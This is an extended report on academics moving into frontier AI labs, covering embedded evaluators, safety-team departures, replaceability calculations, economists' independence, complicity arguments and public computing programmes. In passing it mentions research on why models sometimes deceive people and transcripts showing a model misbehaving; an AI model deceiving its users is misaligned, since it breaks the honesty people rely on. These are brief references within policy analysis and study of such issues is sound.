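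Theoretical work needs the least access. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer, so researchers need a capable model to work on. According to Fortune (2023), Christiano left to do more conceptual research and wrote that OpenAI "isn't the best" place for it. He then ran a small non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

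Researchers can often use open-weight models to study what happens inside large models, such as how they store information or why they sometimes deceive people. The three-month lag behind the leading models hardly affects that work, but it is a serious limitation for anyone asking whether a particular new model is safe to release. Lab staff are also more than three months ahead, because the leading labs have stronger models that they have not released.

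In autumn 2026 two companies gave some outsiders internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

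OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Both arrangements came two years after 80,000 Hours last substantially revised its guidance, and they weaken the claim that only employees can get access. But Anthropic's covers only six people, and both companies chose whom to admit. Evaluators can find and report a danger, but the company still decides how to train the next model. So a researcher may no longer need to join a lab to detect problems, but still has a good reason to join if they want to change the training. A professor who resigned to join METR would also leave the same gap at the university as one who joined Anthropic.

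Some academics have used the output of an unreleased model without changing jobs, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did with the proof from Anthropic's internal model. But safety research rarely produces anything as self-contained as a proof. A transcript can show that a model misbehaved once, but researchers need to run the model to learn how often it misbehaves and why.

Tsimerman is testing how much mathematicians can contribute to AI safety with only partial access to a lab. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, reports that he hopes to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluate AI's progress and understand its decisions. In September he also became scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, an organisation outside the labs with an initial $10 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The institute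 will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop advanced models, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. If the visiting faculty produce useful safety research, that will be evidence that mathematicians need regular contact with a lab more than a job there.

### Can safety staff change a company's decisions?

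Jan Leike's experience at OpenAI is the best-known evidence against the third premise. In 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Leike and Sutskever, to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company publicly promised the team 20% of its compute. In May 2024 Leike resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to 80,000 Hours, several senior safety staff left that spring, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had reportedly not received the promised compute.

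Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (August 2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said their number had fallen from about 30 to 16.

Leike had a senior post, a co-founder as his co-leader and a public promise of resources. If he could not get the compute, a new recruit from a university should not expect to do better. But within weeks he had joined Anthropic to do much the same job. Fortune (2024) suggested that a commitment to safety might help companies win staff. Safety researchers would then have some bargaining power for as long as rival labs want to hire them. A professor on leave has more, because the university has to take them back.

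More safety staff left in early 2026, and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes several cases from one week in February. OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up". News also emerged that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January, after she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic with a letter about "interconnected crises", of which AI was only one.

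These cases are weaker evidence than Leike's. Achiam's team may have finished its work, Hitzig objected to a business decision, and outsiders can't tell why OpenAI fired Beiermeister. But the cases show that a company can remove a safety executive or close a safety team whenever it chooses.

There are few documented cases of staff changing a company's decision. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credits OpenAI employees with one, in which they raised concerns about the company's political activities and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. Their influence was over the company's politics rather than how it trains or releases its models.

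The most dramatic case of staff influence came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, alleging that he had been dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and new members replaced most of the board. Staff can evidently overturn a company's most important decision if nearly all of them act together. But this case had little to do with making AI safer, and the staff defeated a non-profit board whose duty was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits.

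80,000 Hours advises readers not to make this kind of influence a big reason for joining. It is more hopeful that a responsible company can influence its competitors. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter precautions as its models become more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within about a year. Anthropic's example probably helped, though governments were also pressing companies for such policies.

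A professor can also influence a lab from its board. Zico Kolter was head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department when he joined OpenAI's board in 2024 (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*). He chairs the safety committee, which can halt a model's release. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted one. It also quotes a critic who was unsure whether the company's safety commitments would mean much in practice.

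In September 2026, five years after leaving OpenAI's staff, Christiano joined the same committee and the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. On paper, committee members have more power over releases than almost any safety researcher OpenAI could hire. They can also keep their university jobs, as the Carnegie Mellon professor did, but a company has only a few such seats.

### Where one more careful person matters most

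In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) argues that ten thoughtful employees could substantially reduce the risk from a careless AI company, even on a minimal budget. Many more people who worry about AI would work outside the company than inside it, so he wants outsiders to do research that those ten could apply. On this view, outsiders have more time and freedom, but they need someone at the company to use their methods.

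In an online discussion of the essay, *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, Shlegeris makes an exception for Anthropic because it already has many people who would try to introduce reasonable precautions, so one more adds less. That conflicts with 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb to prefer a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams working on them.

The two recommendations differ over how much a careless company would let its safety staff do. Another participant in the discussion thought Shlegeris had far overestimated the staff's influence and resources. Leike's case supports that objection for research that needs a lot of compute, since he didn't get what OpenAI had promised even though its leaders said they took the risks seriously. His case is less relevant to precautions that take few resources, such as checking an AI agent's actions before it carries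 them out. Ten people might be able to introduce those without much help from management.

### Replaceability in numbers

Suppose a company has one safety job to fill, and the runner-up would do it 90% as well as the preferred candidate. The preferred candidate then adds only the remaining 10% by accepting, whether the work is good or harmful.

The preferred candidate's research might reduce the risk from AI by 100 units and add 40 by helping the company move faster, a net benefit of 60. If the runner-up's research would reduce risk by 90 and add 36, a net benefit of 54, the preferred candidate lowers risk by 6 units more by joining. If the preferred candidate's research instead added 140 units by speeding up development, the net harm would be 40, compared with 36 from the runner-up, and joining would raise risk by 4. Replaceability therefore reduces the good and the harm by the same proportion,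 so a researcher can't use it to excuse the harm while claiming full credit for the good.

However, the company might not hire the runner-up if the preferred candidate declines. If *p* is the chance that it would and *q* is the quality of the runner-up's work relative to the preferred candidate's, joining adds 1 − *pq* of the value of the preferred candidate's work.

| Chance the company would fill the post anyway | Runner-up's work relative to the preferred candidate's | Share of the work that joining adds |
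|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 55% |
| 0% | any | 100% |

80,000 Hours thinks people are less replaceable than they assume. A job offer is evidence that the company expects someone to do better than the runner-up, and high salaries and rapid hiring suggest a shortage of able people. If a company would hire both candidates, neither takes the other's place, so each adds nearly all of their own work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* also describes labs hiring repeatedly from the same small pool. 80,000 Hours also objects on moral grounds that, by common sense, people have a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if someone else would do it.

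How hard a researcher is to replace depends on the job as well as the person. When Tsimerman announced his move, the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". Very few people could replace Tsimerman in number theory, but OpenAI might find many people who could do routine safety testing as well as he can. He is much harder to replace if the job really is to apply mathematical verification to AI.

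The 90% calculation also assumes that the two candidates differ by the same proportion in everything they do. Supporters of joining usually mean that a careful person would replace a less careful one. If both would add 40 units of risk by speeding up development, but the careful candidate would remove 100 units and the other only 50, the careful candidate lowers risk by 50 units by joining, rather than 6.

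The opposite can happen with a candidate who is no more careful than the runner-up but much better at making models useful. Both might reduce risk by 100 units, while the abler candidate adds 80 by speeding up development and the runner-up adds 40. The abler candidate would then reduce risk by 20 overall and the runner-up by 60, so risk is 40 units higher if the abler candidate joins.

### The empty post and the displaced candidate

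A professor who joins a lab also stops teaching and doing research at the university. In the first example, joining improved matters by 6 units. If the professor's university work were worth 20 units and the post stayed empty, the net loss would be 14. If a replacement did that work 80% as well, the university would lose only 4 units and the net gain would be 2. 80,000 Hours writes its advice for people at every career stage and does not account for this loss, though it lists academic research groups among the good alternatives to a lab.

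The loss may be smaller when a professor's field is changing. Cohen reports that Tsimerman had moved away from his main research areas and stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he was unsure about the future of mathematics. If his doubts are justified, Toronto loses less by his absence than his prize would suggest. The podcast TOE still describes him as grieving as he temporarily leaves academia.

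What the runner-up does next can matter more than either job. With the university post empty, the overall loss was 14. If the runner-up then did safety research worth 30 at a non-profit that would otherwise have found nobody, the result would be a gain of 16. If they instead joined a team making models more powerful and did 30 units of harm, the loss would grow to 44. These units are invented, but they show how easily an effect outside the lab can outweigh the 10% counted in the simplest calculation. The harmful case is not far-fetched, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles.

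A well-known professor also sets an example. Students and colleagues who see a Fields medallist join OpenAI may look for jobs there too, and most vacancies there are not in safety. One follower who is good at making models more capable could cancel out much of what the professor adds to safety. Others might follow him into safety research, which his new institute is meant to encourage.

### Speed, credibility and the people who would take the job instead

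Even successful safety research can speed up the AI race. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models easier to control but also pleasant and useful enough to sell, and ChatGPT depended on it. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does.

One researcher probably has little effect on the speed of AI progress. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would increase their number by a 6,000th. If those authors made all the field's progress and contributed equally, one more would bring forward each year's progress by about an hour and a half. But researchers don't contribute equally, and someone who finds a better way to train the largest models might save a company months. 80,000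 Hours is wary of the argument that one researcher makes little difference, because people could use it to justify unethical work.

Slower progress is also not always safer. If AI research slows while chip production keeps growing, developers could use the accumulated computing power to make a sudden jump once research speeds up again. Society would then have less time to adapt, and safety researchers would have less time to study models similar to the dangerous ones. This argument would not apply to a pause that also limited the supply of chips.

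Credibility may be a bigger problem than speed. Tiku points out that a company gains some of an outside expert's authority when it hires an academic. A respected professor in the safety division can reassure regulators, customers and other recruits as soon as the hire is announced, while the research may take years or fail. If that reassurance delays regulation, the professor could make AI more dangerous even if none of their research is harmful.

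Coxon made a similar criticism of the labs. He considered their safety work inadequate against the commercial pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that people there believe AI could kill everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Both thought the danger was serious, but Coxon left the company and Hubinger stayed.

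The usual reply to Coxon is that if careful people refuse these jobs, less careful people will take them. In the calculations above, the reply works when the company would certainly fill the post and the replacement would be about as able but less careful. That is plausible for jobs such as deciding whether a model is ready for release, but less so for a research post created to attract one famous professor, which the company might otherwise leave empty. The reply also depends on a lab keeping the trust of governments and customers after careful people have visibly abandoned it, and no leading lab has yet faced such a boycott.

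The reply could also justify staying in almost any job indefinitely, since there is nearly always someone less careful. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to be ready to quit, and to keep savings and friends outside the company to make that possible. Leike's experience suggests agreeing on some terms before starting, including how much compute the work will get and who can delay a release. A professor on leave has a natural date for checking whether the company kept to those terms, because the university will ask whether they are coming back.

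## The case for declining, and the economists hired to study AI's effects

Some researchers who could work at a frontier lab choose not to. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, argue that as labs draw professors and students away from universities, society may lose the outside expertise it needs to judge the companies and govern what they build.

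The economists AI companies hired in 2026 are a good test of that argument. An economist who studies whether AI will destroy jobs and then joins a company that sells AI has an employer with a direct interest in the answer.

### Knowledge inside the "Silicon Tower"

Chandar and Frazier start from the claim that knowledge of AI is concentrating in a few companies, which they call the "Silicon Tower". Lab staff use models months ahead of anything the public can try. Chandar and Frazier also cite OpenAI's estimate that AI agents do 3.1 days of work for every day its median researcher works.

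The figure probably overstates the labs' advantage. OpenAI made the estimate itself, and the agents may do some work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Professors can also use agents, though with older models and smaller budgets.

For the argument to hold, the public must also need experts who don't depend on the companies. Legislators can't test a frontier model or check a forecast of job losses, so they have to decide whom to trust. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, told the Lawfare podcast that more voices were needed outside the frontier labs. Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, who heads the University of Wisconsin's new computing and AI college, gives universities that role in WisBusiness' *UW AI dean says universities should be ‘counterbalance’ to industry* (2026).

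Independent experts don't have to be professors, however. Nguyen works at a think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, much AI safety research has moved from universities to companies and to non-profits that have more money and can act faster. An economist who left Stanford for a think tank would be as useful to Congress as before. The need for independent experts is therefore a reason to stay out of the labs, but not necessarily to stay at a university.

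Finally, each departure has to matter, and it does only if few people have the relevant knowledge. Molly Kinder, who runs a new organisation that studies AI's impact on workers, told Tiku that "there isn't an endless bench of experts" who know the technology well and have the public's trust. The number of such experts depends on the subject. Known departures in 2026 were a tiny share of all computing professors, but if 30 economists had a serious reputation for work on AI and jobs, the three who joined Google and Anthropic that year would be 10% of them.

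New researchers can also enter academia. According to the 2026 AI Index, as cited by the Linux Foundation, the recent increase in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into academic jobs rather than industry. That is encouraging for computer science, but new graduates need years to earn the kind of trust Kinder means, and few AI doctorates are in economics.

### Economists and philosophers at the labs

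The best-known recruits from economics have all kept their university posts, while two philosophers gave theirs up.

| Researcher | University and field | Company | University post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad Jones | Stanford, economics | Anthropic | On leave |
| Anton Korinek | Virginia, economics | Anthropic | On leave |
| Alexander Imas | Chicago, economics | Google | On leave |
| Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji | Duke, economics | OpenAI | On leave |
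| Ben Levinstein | Illinois, philosophy | Anthropic | Gave it up |
| Lisa Miracchi Titus | Denver, philosophy | Meta | Gave it up |

Titus is in the table because a reader of Leiter Reports mentioned her in response to the blog's question about whether Levinstein was the first tenured philosopher to leave for an AI company. Six people are too few to show that economists are more cautious than philosophers.

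Korinek was among the first recruits to the Anthropic Institute, an in-house research group led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. When Anthropic announced the institute in March 2026, it said the staff would have information that only the builders of frontier AI possess and would report "candidly" on what they learned. In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (2026), it promised to publish the findings, along with more detailed data on how people use Claude at work and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic drew up this agenda with staff from across the company and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission.

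These commitments are stronger than a general statement of good intentions because outsiders can check whether the data appear. But Anthropic did not specify in either announcement who decides whether a finding is fit to publish, or whether an economist could publish one over the company's objection. It has already given up any veto over reports by METR's embedded evaluators. A similar promise to Korinek and Jones would answer much of the criticism. Leiter Reports mentioned no terms for Levinstein's research.

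Zoë Hitzig, another recruit, joined the Anthropic Institute soon after resigning from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, but Hitzig feared the promise would fail because the company was building something that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026). Anthropic has such incentives too, because a candid report on job losses could drive away customers or prompt regulation.

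Several recruits also have public roles. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, appointed Jones to help lead an advisory group on productivity and jobs as AI advances. Anthropic told Tiku that Jones serves as an independent expert. His Stanford institute, SIEPR, ran the headline *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Calling him a Stanford economist is accurate, since he is on leave, but it shows how a professor can keep an outsider's authority while working for a company.

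Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic to working for it. According to Social Science Space (2026), he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January and became director of Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in July. By August he had left both positions for a job at the company.

### Do economists need inside access?

Anthropic argues that research on AI's social and economic effects, like safety research, requires close contact with frontier systems. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, is more sceptical. She had pushed OpenAI to share data on how people use ChatGPT. But when policymakers asked her about jobs at a summit in India, she had to explain that a worker's conversations with a chatbot provide only part of the answer. She told Tiku that watching a company redesign its whole workflow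 can reveal that an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, which usage data can't.

On this view, employers and payroll firms hold some of the best evidence, rather than AI labs. Chandar's own research supports it. In 2025 he and two Stanford colleagues, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen, used records from the payroll company ADP to show that employment of workers in their early twenties had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others. None of them had to join a lab to do this, but one of their measures of exposure used data on Claude that Anthropic had published, so outsiders also benefit when a company has economists who press it to share.

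Kinder was confident that the new recruits would push Google and Anthropic to release more data, and she credited Anthropic with having already shared a good deal. But she worried that the public would lose the recruits as commentators if they could no longer speak freely.

Kristin Harlan, head of communications at Stanford's business school, where Jones works, disputed that such departures are harmful and said that ties with industry complement the school's mission, The News International reports. Stanford lets tenured professors take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector. If everyone used the full allowance, more than a quarter of the tenured faculty would be away at any time. Dean Sarah Soule, who had said she worried about losing faculty, pointed out that universities still offer the freedom to pursue slow research with no immediate commercial result.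 An economist on leave at a lab gives up that freedom for up to two years, then returns to a protected job and can publish whatever the company's confidentiality rules allow.

### How a job can limit what researchers say

Most companies review papers before publication to protect trade secrets, and a company can usually use the same review to keep an economist quiet without ordering it. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He named no companies, so nobody can check the claim. But he chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by staff of leading AI firms, so he has little obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's faults.

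The best-documented dispute over company review of research happened at Google in 2020. Managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She objected and soon left, though she and Google disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work. The paper appeared at a conference the following year.

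Review can mislead the public even if every published paper is sound. Suppose a company's economists complete ten good studies. Five find that AI reduces employment, and five find that it does not. If the company publishes all five reassuring studies and only two of the others, 71% of the published studies will be reassuring, though the full set was evenly split. In July, Google released a report finding that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, on the same day that the Pew Research Center reported that 49% of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Google's finding may well be right, but to judge it, readers would need to know what else its researchers had found and whether they could have published the opposite result.

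Confidentiality has a different effect, because it covers what people know rather than what they write. An economist who learns in confidence that the next model can do most of an accountant's work can't use that fact in a forecast, or explain to a legislator why their forecast has changed. The duty usually continues after the job ends, so a professor who returns from leave may understand the subject better than before but be unable to teach part of it.

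Shares give staff a financial stake in the company's reputation. But one critical paper would hardly change the value of a company as large as Anthropic, so the larger risk for most people is losing the job before they have earned the shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Giving up the shares made his criticism of the labs more credible, but few people could afford to do the same.

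In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the safety researchers who left that year, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped the clause and released most former employees from the promise. The episode shows that publicity can change such terms quickly, but also that they can operate for years without outsiders knowing.

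A company can also limit research by choosing which questions its staff study. John Langford helped set up AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people at Microsoft Research. In September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into the company's main AI division. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) writes that the division's leaders had a philosophy of building larger models that was "aggressively not research". Langford gives one side of an internal disagreement, but the move resembles Google's reassignment of the AlphaFold team.

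The choice can be subtler for economists. Mishkin thinks AI companies sometimes concentrate on a future in which AI automates every job, and look less closely at how it might make existing jobs worse. Anthropic's agenda includes some awkward topics, such as whether AI will give large firms more reason to monitor their workers, and whether using AI will increase firms' market power. But its economic questions are about companies that use AI, and none covers the profits or market power of the few companies that sell it, which an independent competition specialist would probably want to study first.

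### Silence before and after the job

The prospect of a job can affect people who have never worked for a lab. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher and professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on his former floor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. Someone in that position may avoid a topic or soften a policy recommendation years before applying. If Casper is right, counting professors overstates the number of independent experts. He announced in May that he would never work for a large technology company. A public refusal is more useful than a private one because readers of his work then know he isn't hoping for an offer.

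Leaving a company can free a researcher to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, at 75, so that he could warn about AI's dangers without having to consider how his words affected the company. He did not accuse Google of silencing him, and said it had acted responsibly. Hinton was rich, famous and close to retirement, and he still felt he could not speak freely while Google paid him. A younger researcher with unvested shares would probably feel more constrained.

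Many lab employees have nevertheless spoken out. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers as rebelling against their companies. But calling for rules that would bind every lab is safer than publishing evidence that your own employer's product puts people out of work. The labs' economists would show their independence more clearly by publishing such evidence.

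### Evidence from medicine and central banks

No study has yet compared what economists at AI labs conclude about jobs with what academics conclude, but research in medicine offers some guidance. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined research on how the findings of drug and medical device studies vary with who funds them. Studies funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. The usual measures of quality did not explain the difference. A company can get favourable results without falsifying anything, for example by testing its drug against a weak competitor.

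Central banks are a closer comparison, because they employ economists to study the effects of their own policies. In *Fifty Shades of QE* (2021), Brian Fabo and colleagues examined 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. Central bank staff reported larger benefits for output than academics did. Staff who reported larger effects also tended to have better careers afterwards.

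Central bankers may understand the policy better, and economists at AI labs could make the same defence. The link between findings and careers is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that an employer can shape findings through promotion, even without rules about what anyone may publish. A similar comparison of lab and university economists should be possible once the labs have published a few dozen papers. It would be more convincing if outsiders could analyse the same data, because the labs' better information could not then explain any remaining difference.

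### The argument from complicity

The arguments for declining so far have been about consequences, mainly what the public loses. The argument from complicity is that people should not contribute to a project they believe is reckless or unjust, even if someone else would do the same work in their place.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a young family, is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and advance the work faster. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what *we* do, and that we can't treat our deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation.

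Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) added an account of responsibility in large groups. So many airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden that the absence of any one of them would have changed nothing. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, none of the airmen was responsible for the destruction. Kutz concludes instead that people share responsibility for what they knowingly take part in. A lab with thousands of staff raises the same problem.

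Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, made this kind of appeal in October 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he asks researchers he trained whether they want to be part of an effort that may push humanity towards the brink. He admits that he ignored such warnings for years, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He says he isn't judging those who stay. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he wants them to join LawZero, his non-profit laboratory, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

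His letter makes both an argument about complicity and predictions. His claim that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough could turn out to be false. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* relies almost entirely on predictions like this, for example that methods for controlling models also make them easier to sell. Evidence that safety research reduced risk overall would defeat that argument, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the whole project is wrong.

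Alexander Turner, a former Berkeley postdoctoral researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind after Google signed a contract in April 2026 that let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes spending months trying to prevent the contract. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules. The contract stated that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. Turner considered that wording unenforceable and concluded that he could not stay in good conscience.

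Dean's position shows how hard such a commitment can be to apply. In 2018 he signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought the pledge obliged Dean to resign once Google signed the contract. Dean may have thought that working on Gemini didn't amount to supporting such weapons, or that the contract's wording was adequate. He signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and he left Google in August to found a start-up, though there is no public evidence that he left because of the contract. Turner warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

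Other critics object to harms that have already happened. In 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text to make ChatGPT safer. Someone who thinks AI companies built their models by exploiting such workers, or by taking writers' work without permission, has a reason to refuse a job at one whether or not AI ever threatens humanity.

Which jobs people should refuse depends on what they object to. Turner's objection would not rule out a lab that turned down such contracts, and Hitzig's objection to advertising did not stop her from joining Anthropic. Bengio's objection applies to every company in the race. A critic of low pay might accept a job once the pay improved.

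### Replies to the complicity argument

A common reply is that someone can contribute to a company without contributing to the wrong it does. An army doctor can treat soldiers in an unjust war without sharing the blame for the war. A researcher who tests a model for dangers, or an economist who measures job losses, may likewise be limiting the harm. The comparison is less persuasive if the company uses their work to sell the model or their names to reassure regulators.

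Declining a job at a lab reduces a person's complicity but doesn't end it. A professor who stays at Berkeley still trains students who will join OpenAI and publishes ideas that Google can use. Casper would accept money that came from AI labs through a third party, partly because federal funding for science has become uncertain. He told Tiku it is hard to do AI research "without ever touching something that's questionable". These contributions aren't all equal, since a professor whose former student joins a lab has much less control over the result than someone who trains the model.

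Williams did not think integrity always comes first. In his other example, a traveller can save 19 of 20 prisoners by shooting one himself, and Williams thought the traveller probably should. The complicity argument would likewise carry little weight if a researcher had good evidence that joining a lab would prevent a catastrophe, but few people who receive an offer have evidence nearly that strong.

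### What declining costs

Chandar and Frazier's claim about the concentration of knowledge also counts against their decision. If the people who understand frontier AI increasingly work in the labs, those who stay outside will be independent but less well informed. Bengio concedes that lab staff have far more information and resources than the public. How much this disadvantage matters depends on the research question. An outsider may learn more about lost jobs from payroll records than from Claude's usage data. But an outsider who wants to know what next year's models will be able to do has to rely on the labs or wait until the models are released.

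Independence may also reduce an expert's influence. Casper said he made his public refusal after a friend who works in Congress told him that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some industry affiliation. The story is second-hand, but if lawmakers do have this preference, fewer of them may listen to an expert who turns down an industry job in order to serve the public.

Universities have financial ties of their own to AI companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of those whose funding they could identify, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco industry, which paid for research partly to improve its image and find sympathetic scientists. It showed that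 the money was widespread, but not that it changed the professors' findings.

Companies also supply tools. According to CITRIS's *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?*, academics must often work with technology companies to get adequate support. Anthropic agreed to give economists at the University of Chicago access to Claude and training in using it for research on AI and the economy. Imas's colleagues there can therefore depend on an AI company without leaving their department. Schmidt (2026), in *Stanford cements deals with AI tools, sparking criticism*, reports that Stanford made an agreement with Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and by December was offering three AI tools to everyone at the university. Some Stanford professors criticised that decision.

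A professor who relies on a company's tools is still much freer than an employee. Anthropic could end Chicago's access to Claude, but it can't dismiss a tenured economist there, review their papers or assign them a different question. Declining a job therefore preserves much of a professor's independence, but not all of it if they rely on the company's tools.

Researchers also have obligations beyond their university. George, in Williams's example, has a family to support, and a researcher with children and debts may reasonably put those obligations first. Others may feel they owe most to their science and can answer their research question only with a lab's models. A university also has a weak claim to the loyalty of someone to whom it offers a series of short contracts.

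Declining is easiest for people with tenure, who keep a secure and fairly well-paid job. A postdoctoral researcher who turns down a lab may have no permanent post to fall back on. If the public needs experts to stay independent, it is asking researchers without secure jobs to make the largest sacrifice.

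## Proposals for keeping AI research in universities

Universities and governments could try to keep AI researchers in universities by buying them more computing power, building AI models in public, funding special posts, raising pay or restricting leave. Each proposal rests on an assumption about why researchers leave, and hardly anyone has checked whether these measures change their decisions.

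### Public computing

Public computing programmes could help keep researchers who would otherwise leave because they need more chips. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on computers that government agencies, universities and companies contribute. According to GovExec (2026), its private partners included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the pilot would have expired in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the programme served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

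In September 2026 the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the programme. The money will pay for a single national portal, training and user support. It won't pay for chips, because the NSF's call for proposals excluded buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the initial pilot had the capacity of about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though most of it was not available all year. Shared equally among 900 teams, that is five or six chips each. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey which found that a typical academic AI researcher could already use about four chips at a time. Donations from companies can sound larger than they are. The NSF announced that the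 cloud company Voltage Park would give the pilot one million hours of H100 time, which is equivalent to 114 chips running for a year.

Britain's counterpart, the AI Research Resource, gives free computing time to researchers, start-ups and other small companies. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that its Bristol cluster had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and its Cambridge cluster had 1,024 Intel chips, the same as in July 2025. The University of Cambridge has since launched another machine, Zenith.

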